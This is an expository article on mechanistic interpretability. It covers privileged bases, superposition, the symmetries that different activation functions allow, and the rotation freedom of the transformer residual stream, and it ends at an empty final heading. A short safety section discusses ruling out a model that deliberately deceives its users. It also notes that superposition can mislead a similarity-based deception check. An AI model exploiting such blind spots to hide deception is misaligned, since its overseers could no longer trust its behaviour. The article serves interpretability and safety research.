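# Privileged bases, activation functions and superposition in neural networks

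## Features, neurons and the choice of axes

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that a neural network's design or training makes different from all other directions in a layer. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Both terms belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained network's internal numbers how it arrives at its outputs. A privileged basis and superposition both affect whether a researcher can pick out a single neuron and say what it stands for. An activation function, the simple nonlinear step between a network's matrices, can make single neurons worth examining, but they can still be hard to interpret if the layer has fewer dimensions than properties to represent.

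### A layer as a point in space

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of n numbers, its activations. This list is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with n axes. For example, the activations (3, 4) are a point three units to the right of the origin and four up, at a distance of five. If we rotate the axes until the horizontal axis passes through the point, its coordinates become (5, 0), but the point does not move, and its distances and angles to other points stay the same.

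A basis is a choice of axes, and rotating the axes gives another basis. The same point can have coordinates (3, 4) in one basis and (5, 0) in another, and neither description is more correct. If the next layer receives the activations only through a matrix, which computes weighted sums of them, we can rotate the activations and build the reverse rotation into the matrix without changing what the network computes. The choice of first coordinate is then arbitrary.

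An elementwise activation function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It leaves (5, 0) unchanged but turns (3, −4), which is the same distance from the origin, into (3, 0). Its effect on a vector depends on the vector's direction relative to the axes, so these axes are no longer interchangeable with any others.

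### The two parts of a transformer that matter here

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. A standard layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each token by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer in essentially this form, omitting a rescaling step known as layer normalisation:

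h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = B σ(A h′ + a) + b

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. The matrix A maps the stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. The activation function σ then acts on each entry of that vector, and the matrix B maps the result back to the stream's length. The vectors a and b are learned constants. In the MLP block, σ is the only elementwise function applied to the coordinates.

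In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes back to it through another. They concluded that the stream has no privileged basis, whereas the activations inside the MLP do. However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some of the stream's axes stand out after training, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

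In the strict usage, a neuron is a coordinate of a layer to which an activation function applies, such as one entry of an MLP's hidden vector. Some researchers call any coordinate of any hidden vector a neuron, including those of the residual stream, so the claim that "neurons are meaningful" can mean two different things.

### What a feature is

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a picture containing a curve or a text being in French. The term has proved difficult to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of much of the current vocabulary, considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would admit "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". The second requires that humans understand the property, which could exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding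 network relies on but nobody yet has a concept for. The paper tentatively adopts the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it calls this slightly circular. The third also defines features in terms of neurons, so a property spread over many neurons in a real network counts as a feature only if a larger network, which nobody has trained, would dedicate a neuron to it.

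In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the associated behaviour. This definition requires more evidence, because one has to intervene on the network as well as observe it, and it does not specify the structure's shape.

In most of the theory the shape is a direction. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the layer's space and a value xᵢ on the current input, and the activation vector is the sum

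h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A feature is basis-aligned when its direction lies along one of the axes, so that a single neuron carries it. A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars apparently have no visual element in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), citing work by Dreyer and colleagues, describes neuron 1929 in the penultimate layer of the image classifier ResNet50, which responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

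### Two causes of a polysemantic neuron

Such a neuron can arise for either of two reasons, and they have quite different consequences.

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, and let the features point along w₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, since their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, but neither lies along an axis. If the first feature has the value 3 and the second the value 2, the layer's vector (before any activation function acts on it) is

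3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 3.4).

Both features affect both neurons, so each neuron is polysemantic, and neither 1.2 nor 3.4 can be interpreted by itself. The layer has still lost no information, since the dot product of (1.2, 3.4) with w₁ is 3 and with w₂ is 2. The neurons are polysemantic only because of the choice of axes, and rotating the axes to align with the two feature directions makes both neurons monosemantic.

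Now give the same two neurons three features. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so at least one pair must overlap. The most even arrangement places them 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it as a worked example. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Reading a feature off by a dot product with its own direction, which has length 1, therefore gives

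readout of feature i = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all other features j.

The sum is the interference, a false signal in one feature's readout caused by the activity of other features. When only the first feature is active, at value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If feature values are never negative, applying a ReLU to the readouts sets the two false ones to zero and recovers the features exactly. When the first two features are both active at value 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. When all three are active at value 1, their directions cancel and the layer's vector is (0, 0), so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

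Rotating the axes does not help here, because a rotation preserves angles and so the dot products stay at −0.5 in any basis. This is superposition proper, and only adding dimensions or removing features can eliminate it. A network can still work with superposition when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because harmful combinations of active features are then rare. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room than the plane, since the number of directions that are within a fixed tolerance of being at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

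In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw the rotated and overlapping arrangements side by side but study only overlap, asking what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. Other papers conflate the two. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to change basis, which explains the rotated case but not the overlapping one. The opposite mistake, inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons, is probably more common, and Barez and colleagues warn against it. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature, and they still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the coordinate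 system, from overlap, which is a property of the feature directions themselves.

Superposition therefore does not require neurons, and there is reason to expect it in the residual stream too. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The stream has to carry the outputs of all these neurons to later layers.

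### Four demands of increasing strictness

*Toy Models of Superposition* arranges these ideas as four properties that a representation may have, each stricter than the one before.

The weakest property is decomposability, which means that the activations split into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features. Without it, one could understand the layer only as a whole.

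Linearity is the further claim that each feature is a direction, so that the sum given above holds. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that decomposability and linearity are widespread in neural networks. Researchers have since found counterexamples to linearity, including features that seem to need several dimensions. The 2026 survey treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

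Formally, the absence of superposition requires the matrix WᵀW to be invertible, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of these directions. For the two rotated features, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is invertible. For the three features at 120°, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, so every row sums to zero and no inverse exists. WᵀW is never invertible when there are more features than dimensions.

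The strictest property is basis alignment, which requires every feature direction to have a single nonzero entry, so that one neuron carries the feature. If the directions have a few nonzero entries, the representation is partially basis-aligned. The two rotated features have the first three properties but not this one. Basis alignment is also the only one of the four that presupposes a privileged basis, since alignment with arbitrary axes would mean nothing.

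Definitions of superposition differ. Two features in a plane at an angle of 60° have overlapping directions, but their matrix of dot products is invertible, and a suitable linear readout separates them perfectly. They are therefore not in superposition by the invertibility test. They are in superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues, which requires overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers the values. The older and more common definition, which requires more features than dimensions, excludes them.

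### Permission without a guarantee

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues say that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if the basis is privileged, and add that features often fail to align with neurons even then.

Experience with language models at least partly supports them. In 2021 the same group saw reason for optimism about interpreting MLP neurons, because the activation function should encourage features to align with neurons and the MLP layer is four times wider than the residual stream. But they found most of these neurons very hard to interpret, apart from some at about 5% of the model's depth that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. By contrast, early layers of the image model InceptionV1 contain many neurons that clearly detect curves.

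More recent evidence is more favourable to neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Descriptions based on neurons were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to find feature directions in activations. This is good evidence that the neuron axes are useful for tracing a computation, but weaker evidence that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement may do something unrelated on other text.

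An axis can be special without having a single meaning. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* and test it. They matched individual coordinates across language models by how similarly the coordinates responded to 627 sentences, then repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's axes. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 model pairs, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary.

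### Why it matters for safety

One practical reason for interest in this is that a developer would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a network's features would make it possible to make claims about all of them, including that certain mechanisms do not occur. In a network with a privileged basis and no superposition, the features would be the neurons, so listing the neurons would list every feature. Somebody would still have to interpret each neuron correctly.

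If features were only rotated relative to the neurons, the neurons would no longer correspond to individual features, but a complete list of features would still be possible because there would be no more features than dimensions. With superposition, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, and one cannot tell from the architecture how many to look for. Elhage and colleagues therefore count as a solution any method that makes all the features enumerable, whether by building networks without superposition or by finding the feature directions after training.

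Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. A researcher worried about manipulation might measure the cosine similarity between a model's activations on a new input and its activations on known examples of deceptive text. When unrelated features have overlapping directions, a feature unrelated to deception can produce a high score.

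## Which changes of axes an activation function allows

With no activation function between two layers, the second layer can undo any invertible change of axes, not only a rotation. Suppose the first layer computes h = W₁x + b₁ and the second computes y = W₂h + b₂. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁, b₁ with Mb₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Mh. It leaves y unchanged for every input, because M⁻¹ cancels M in the second layer.

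M can stretch one axis by a factor of 1,000, or it can mix coordinates. For example, the matrix that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ + h₂, h₂) turns the hidden vector (3, 4) into (7, 4), and the next layer recovers the 3 by subtracting 4 from 7.

An activation function between the two matrices removes most of this freedom. How much it removes depends on the function.

### A rotation that no later layer can undo

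If there is a ReLU between the two layers, the second layer receives ReLU(z), where z = W₁x + b₁. Inserting M before the ReLU changes this to ReLU(Mz). If some invertible matrix B satisfies ReLU(Mz) = B ReLU(z) for every z, replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ cancels the change.

Let M be the 45-degree rotation, which sends (z₁, z₂) to about (0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂, 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂), and take z = (0, −1). ReLU turns z into (0, 0). The rotated vector Mz is about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). A matrix B with ReLU(Mz) = B ReLU(z) would have to send (0, 0) to (0.71, 0), but every matrix sends zero to zero, so no such B exists.

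Adding a learned constant in the next layer does not help. The vector z = (0, 0) gives (0, 0) both with and without the rotation, so the constant would have to equal (0, 0) for this input and (0.71, 0) for the earlier one. A more powerful next layer would not help either. For z = (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1) without the rotation. With it, Rz is (−1.41, 0) and ReLU gives (0, 0), which is also the rotated layer's output for z = (0, 0). Because the rotated layer gives the same output for two inputs that had different outputs in the original layer, no later function, linear or otherwise, can restore the original output.

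ReLU allows a few rotations. In three dimensions, for example, a turn of 120 degrees about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1) moves the first axis onto the second, the second onto the third and the third onto the first, which only relabels the neurons. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that for a randomly chosen rotation, the probability that some matrix in the next layer can compensate for it on all inputs is zero.

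### The intertwiner group

The same test works for any elementwise function σ. Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of all invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x.

It is a group in the mathematical sense, so combining two allowed changes, or reversing one, gives another allowed change.

Feeding in the unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on each entry. If σ(I) is invertible, the only possible B is σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹. For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B must be A with its negative entries set to zero. When A is the 45-degree rotation, the input (0, −1) rules out this B.

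Godfrey and colleagues then prove that if σ is neither constant nor linear, and is differentiable except at finitely many points, every allowed A is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix. Such an A can relabel and rescale neurons but cannot mix them.

The argument uses the slope σ′. Differentiating row i of the defining equation with respect to xⱼ gives

σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(xⱼ).

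Suppose row i mixes two neurons, so that aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ are both nonzero. Hold xⱼ at a value where σ′(xⱼ) is not zero, and vary xₖ. The right-hand side stays fixed, while the quantity inside σ′ on the left takes every real value. σ′ would then have to be constant, which would make σ a straight line. Each row of A therefore has only one nonzero entry, and these entries must lie in different columns because A is invertible.

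The remaining question for a single neuron is which factors λ have a μ such that σ(λx) = μσ(x) for every number x. The table gives the answers for common activation functions.

| Activation function | Changes it allows | What the next layer must undo |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Relabelling; rescaling each neuron by a positive factor | The same change |
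| Sigmoid | Relabelling | The same relabelling |
| GELU | Relabelling | The same relabelling |
| tanh | Relabelling; flipping the sign of any neuron | The same change |
| Power xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Relabelling; rescaling each neuron by any nonzero factor λ | The relabelling, and a factor of λᵈ |

ReLU allows an axis to be rescaled by a positive factor, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It does not allow negative factors, because when x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero but ReLU(−x) is positive.

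The sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, equals ½ at zero. Setting x = 0 gives ½ = μ/2, so μ is 1, and because the sigmoid always increases, λ must also be 1. This result is slightly too strict for real networks, because the definition lets the next layer apply a matrix but not add a constant. Since sigmoid(−x) equals 1 − sigmoid(x), a next layer with a bias can compensate for a sign flip.

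GELU is x multiplied by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If GELU(λx) = μGELU(x) for all x, cancelling x leaves λΦ(λx) = μΦ(x). At x = 0 this gives μ = λ, so Φ(λx) = Φ(x), which forces λ to be 1. GELU's curve looks much like ReLU's, but multiplying the input by a positive factor other than 1 does not multiply the output by the same factor, as it does for ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues found that, for normally distributed inputs and large λ, replacing GELU(λx) with λGELU(x) causes a root-mean-square error of about 0.127λ.

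Their table omits tanh, but the same test applies. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), tanh allows a factor of −1. For large x, tanh(λx) and tanh(x) both approach 1 or −1, so μ can only be 1 or −1, and the same is then true of λ. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, gives the same set of changes, called the hyperoctahedral group. For example, tanh allows the quarter turn from (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), which ReLU does not.

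When the activation function is a power, the rescaling before it differs from the rescaling after it. Tripling the input of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by nine, so the next layer has to divide by nine. Only pure powers allow this. The polynomial x² + x allows no rescaling, because scaling its input by λ multiplies one term by λ² and the other by λ, and these would have to be equal.

These differences affect how one can interpret a neuron's activation. In a ReLU layer its size is arbitrary, since an equivalent network exists in which the neuron's values are all ten times larger. In a tanh layer its sign is arbitrary. None of the nonlinear cases allows one to replace a neuron with a blend of itself and another neuron.

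All of these activation functions allow their coordinates to be relabelled. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a compiler that uses a network's code to work out which relabellings the whole network permits. In this scheme, an activation function's inputs and outputs must be permuted in the same way, whereas a linear layer's can be permuted differently. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons that can be reordered in this way without affecting any other block.

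### Recovering the axes from the allowed changes

For ReLU, the list of allowed matrices is enough to work out where the neuron axes lie. This follows from Theorem 3.3 of Godfrey and colleagues, which has two parts. First, a matrix belongs to ReLU's intertwiner group exactly when it maps the set of positive half-axes onto itself. Second, any finite set of rays (half-lines that start at the origin) that every matrix in the group maps onto itself contains only half-axes, positive or negative.

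The first part follows from the table. A positive rescaling leaves each half-axis in place, and a relabelling permutes the half-axes. Conversely, a matrix that maps the half-axes onto one another must send each coordinate unit vector to a positive multiple of a coordinate unit vector, so it is a relabelling combined with positive rescalings.

For the second part, take a ray that is not on an axis, such as the one through (1, 1). ReLU allows us to stretch the first coordinate by any positive factor, so allowed matrices carry this ray to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (3.5, 1) and infinitely many others, which no finite set can contain. Stretching a coordinate maps each half-axis to itself, because it either rescales the vectors along the half-axis or leaves them unchanged.

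Godfrey and colleagues call the theorem elementary and suggest only that it could justify the practice of interpreting individual neurons. Their caution seems right, because special axes do not guarantee meaningful neurons.

The second part also depends on rescaling, which GELU does not allow. A layer of two GELU neurons allows only one nontrivial change, swapping the neurons. This exchanges the rays through (1, 2) and (2, 1) and leaves the ray through (1, 1) in place, so the first two rays together, and the third alone, are also finite sets that the group preserves. GELU's allowed changes still map axes to axes, but the group alone is not enough to identify the axes, which are special because GELU is applied to each coordinate separately.

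### A nonlinear function without special axes

It would be natural to conclude that nonlinearity is what makes axes special. There is a simple counterexample, the isotropic tanh, which Bird sets beside the ordinary one:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. The function shortens the vector and keeps its direction. It is nonlinear because doubling the input from (1, 0) to (2, 0) only raises the output from (0.76, 0) to (0.96, 0). Along the axes it equals the elementwise tanh.

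The two functions differ for inputs that don't lie on an axis. For example, the input (0.6, 0.8) also has length 1. The isotropic tanh gives (0.46, 0.61), a vector of length 0.76, as it does for every input of length 1. The elementwise tanh gives (0.54, 0.66), which has length 0.85. The length of its output therefore depends on the input's direction relative to the axes.

An activation function is isotropic if f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every orthogonal matrix R (every rotation and reflection). The isotropic tanh meets this condition because R does not change a vector's length, so f(Rx) = tanh(‖x‖) Rx/‖x‖ = Rf(x). *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) gives the general form as σ(‖x‖) x/‖x‖, where σ is a nonlinear function of a single number. So the special axes of an ordinary layer come from applying the nonlinearity to each coordinate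 separately.

Isotropic functions allow changes of axes that would alter what an ordinary network computes. Any weight matrix factors as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. If W sits between two isotropic functions, R can move forward through one into the next matrix, and Qᵀ can move back through the other into the previous matrix. This leaves only Λ, so each coordinate of one layer connects to just one coordinate of the next. Bird shows that doing this at alternate layers removes close to half of a wide, deep network's parameters without changing its function. The resulting coordinates are convenient, but they come from the learned weights rather than the activation function.

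The same obstacle affects networks designed for rotating objects. Their designers may want the output to turn with the input, as when a network outlines an object in an image. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with elementwise activation functions can be exactly rotation-equivariant only if its output ignores the rotation altogether. Such an output is acceptable for naming the object but useless for outlining it. The difficulty arises because a rotation by a tiny angle never just relabels the coordinates. Some designers therefore use activation functions that act on a vector's length.

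### Functions that mix coordinates and keep the axes

Acting on coordinates one at a time is sufficient to single out axes, but it is not necessary. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

Softmax is not elementwise, since every output depends on every input, but a matrix applied to its outputs still can't generally compensate for a rotation of its inputs. For example, softmax gives (0.5, 0.5) for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation leaves (0, 0) in place and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), for which softmax gives about (0.20, 0.80). A compensating matrix would have to send (0.5, 0.5) to both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.20, 0.80), which is impossible.

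*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) describes the changes that softmax still allows. One can relabel the coordinates, and one can add the same number to all of them, because the shares depend only on the differences between coordinates. The paper applies this to a language model's output layer, where each coordinate belongs to one vocabulary token, and to the routers that select between a model's specialised subnetworks, where each coordinate belongs to one subnetwork. In both places the axes have a meaning by construction. The softmax linear unit, an activation function for MLP layers that multiplies each coordinate by its softmax share, depends on the axes in a similar way.

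FiGLU, from *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), is a more extreme case. It multiplies each coordinate of x by the corresponding coordinate of sigmoid(Fx), where F is a random matrix that mixes the coordinates thoroughly and stays fixed during training. Most elementwise functions allow only relabelling and rescaling, and with probability 1 FiGLU allows neither. Even swapping two neurons changes what the layer computes. An activation function that mixes coordinates therefore still privileges the axes unless the mixing treats all directions alike.

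### Gated and bilinear layers

Many current language models replace the standard MLP block with a gated one. The common version, SwiGLU, computes

W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z). A neuron is now one coordinate of the product, and two rows of weights feed it, one from the gate matrix and one from the up matrix.

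*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* proves that one can relabel these neurons freely, as long as the same permutation applies to all three matrices. It also notes that a general rotation fails for two separate reasons, since neither SiLU nor the coordinatewise product commutes with it.

A SwiGLU neuron can still be rescaled, but only through its up branch. Doubling the up branch's output doubles its product with the gate, and halving the neuron's weights in the down matrix restores the block's output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states this for every invertible diagonal matrix, so the factors can be negative. The gate branch cannot be rescaled this way because SiLU(2z) is not 2SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. That paper also finds that SwiGLU and ReLU blocks both allow one positive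 scaling factor per neuron, but the factor applies to a different pair of matrices in each.

The sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is therefore as arbitrary as its size. If a neuron takes large negative values on French text, an equivalent network has large positive values there instead. Which of the equivalent networks is used can still affect training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling a neuron changes the gradients of its up and down weights in opposite directions, so a training method that clips large gradients may affect two equivalent networks differently.

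A bilinear layer drops SiLU, leaving W_down((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)). It has no activation function in the usual sense, yet it still has special axes. If the two branches produce a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), their coordinatewise product is (0, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). As with ReLU, no matrix can map the zero vector to this nonzero one.

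Suppose that invertible matrices A and C act on the two branches of a bilinear layer, and that some matrix B satisfies (Aa) ⊙ (Cb) = B(a ⊙ b) for all a and b. If a and b are different standard basis vectors, their product is zero, so in every row the entry of A in one column times the entry of C in any other column must be zero. Every row of an invertible matrix has a nonzero entry, so each row of A and C must have exactly one, in the same column for both. The only changes allowed are therefore a permutation of the neurons, shared by both branches, and an independent nonzero rescaling of each neuron in each branch, so the gate can now be rescaled freely but general rotations are still ruled out.

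### What spare neurons add

The intertwiner group contains the changes of axes that work for every vector a layer could receive, whatever the weights in the rest of the network. A network with particular weights may allow more. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study this for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They show that the function-preserving changes they catalogue amount to adding, duplicating and rescaling features, where "feature" means one hidden neuron's response across a set of inputs, a narrower meaning than usual.

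Addition inserts neurons that have no net effect on the output. For example, two new neurons with identical incoming weights and output weights of 5 and −5 always cancel, whatever those incoming weights are. A single neuron with an output weight of zero can also be added. Duplication replaces a neuron with copies that split its output weight, so a neuron with output weight 1 can become two copies with output weights 0.3 and 0.7. Rescaling is the freedom the table lists for ReLU and pure powers, and sign flips count as rescaling by −1.

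Some further changes exploit a relation between a function's values at z and at −z. For ReLU, and also for GELU, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Theiss and colleagues use this to build two networks for a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1)

The two formulas agree for every x, but at x = 2 the first network's neurons output 3, 2 and 1, while the second network's neurons all output 0. This function needs at least three neurons, and no relabelling or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. So even a network with no spare neurons can have an equivalent that no transformation in its intertwiner group produces.

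With spare neurons, the differences can become very large. Researchers often compare two networks by measuring how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of similarities. Theiss and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks whose test inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), one can bring the correlation with any fixed set of reference similarities arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the network's function. For ten such inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

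The axes still cannot be rotated freely. For tanh, every neuron's response in a smallest version of the network also appears, up to rescaling, in all the catalogued equivalents. For ReLU, the equivalents keep at least one neuron for each boundary between active and silent inputs that the function needs, though that neuron may be active on the opposite side. Extra neurons are a larger problem for interpretation, because one neuron may respond cleanly to some property of the input while another cancels its entire effect. A clean response is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the property.

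Training may remove some of these added features. Theiss and colleagues show that, under a condition on the weights, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights in a set of equivalent ReLU networks has no added features. Weight decay, a standard training penalty, encourages small squared weights, but training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of changes is complete, and networks with several hidden layers can have others.

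## Why the residual stream has no built-in axes, and why training adds some

An elementwise activation function rules out general rotations of an MLP block's hidden layer, but the residual stream can still be rotated this way because a matrix stands between it and every neuron. Nothing in this design makes one coordinate of the stream different from another. Some coordinates do stand out in trained models, however, most likely because of the training algorithm.

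### Rotating the stream

Let R be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that its transpose Rᵀ is also its inverse. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right, gives a second model whose stream is Rh wherever the original model's stream is h. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos et al. (2024) prove that the two models compute the same function. Their proof follows the stream from the first layer to the last.

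The stream begins at the embedding, a table with one vector for each token. If we replace each vector e with Re, the stream starts out rotated by R.

An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, which produce its queries, keys and values. The query matrix W_Q becomes W_QRᵀ, and

W_QRᵀ(Rh) = W_Qh,

so the queries are the same numbers as before, and so are the keys and values. The head therefore gives each earlier token the same weight and collects the same information from it. Its output matrix W_O becomes RW_O, so it adds Ru to the stream where it used to add u.

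In the MLP block, the input matrix A becomes ARᵀ, the output matrix B becomes RB and the output constant b becomes Rb. The activation function receives ARᵀRh + a, which equals Ah + a, so every neuron's activation is unchanged. The block's output changes from u to Ru, and adding it to the stream gives Rh + Ru = R(h + u). The unembedding matrix U, which turns the last stream vector into a score for each vocabulary token, becomes URᵀ and produces the same scores.

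For example, suppose a neuron reads a two-dimensional stream with weights (1, 2). If the stream vector is (3, 4), the neuron receives 3 + 8 = 11. The rotation that moves (3, 4) to (5, 0) also turns the weights into (2.2, 0.4), so the neuron still receives 2.2 × 5 = 11.

Attention heads have a similar freedom. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies the same rotation to a head's queries and keys, which preserves their dot products, and a separate rotation to its values. In many current models, rotary position encoding limits the query-key rotation because it acts on fixed pairs of query and key coordinates.

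### What normalisation changes

Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. In the version with one learned scale α, RMSNorm computes

RMSNorm(x) = αx / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

RMS(x) is the vector's length divided by √d. A rotation preserves length, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalised one.

A more general change of axes fails because of the normalisation. *DOTResize* (2025) points out that RMSNorm is compatible with orthogonal matrices but not with invertible matrices in general. For example, stretching one coordinate by a factor of 1,000 would change the vector's length, and the normalisation would then shrink all the other coordinates. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as free to undergo any full-rank linear transformation, but this is true only of the matrices that read from and write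 to it.

Most implementations give each coordinate its own learned gain, and unequal gains do not commute with rotations. However, the gains act just before a matrix reads the stream, so one can multiply them into that matrix and set every gain to 1 without changing the model's function. The rotation then works as before.

LayerNorm, which many older models use, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This sends (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0) but leaves (1, −1, 0) unchanged. The direction in which all coordinates are equal is therefore special, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that rotations that leave this direction in place remain symmetries of the model. A general rotation of GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream has 294,528 free parameters. By van Nierop's formula,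 293,761 remain when the rotation must leave this direction in place.

Ashkboos and colleagues recover the rest by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. Everything written there then has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract and behaves like RMSNorm. In any case, the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so it is no reason for coordinate 5 to behave differently from coordinate 6.

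### One rotation for every layer

The same R must apply throughout the model, because each layer adds its output to a vector that earlier layers have written. Suppose the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). If only the new contribution is rotated by a quarter turn, it becomes (−1, 0), so the sum is (0, 0) and both pieces of information are lost. In the hidden layers of MLP blocks, by contrast, one can relabel the neurons separately in each block.

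Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this constraint when they rotated the stream to align its least important directions with coordinates they could delete. These directions differed from block to block, so they used a different rotation for each block. This required an extra matrix on the path that carries the stream past each block, to convert from one rotation to the next, adding computation that an ordinary transformer does not need.

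### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

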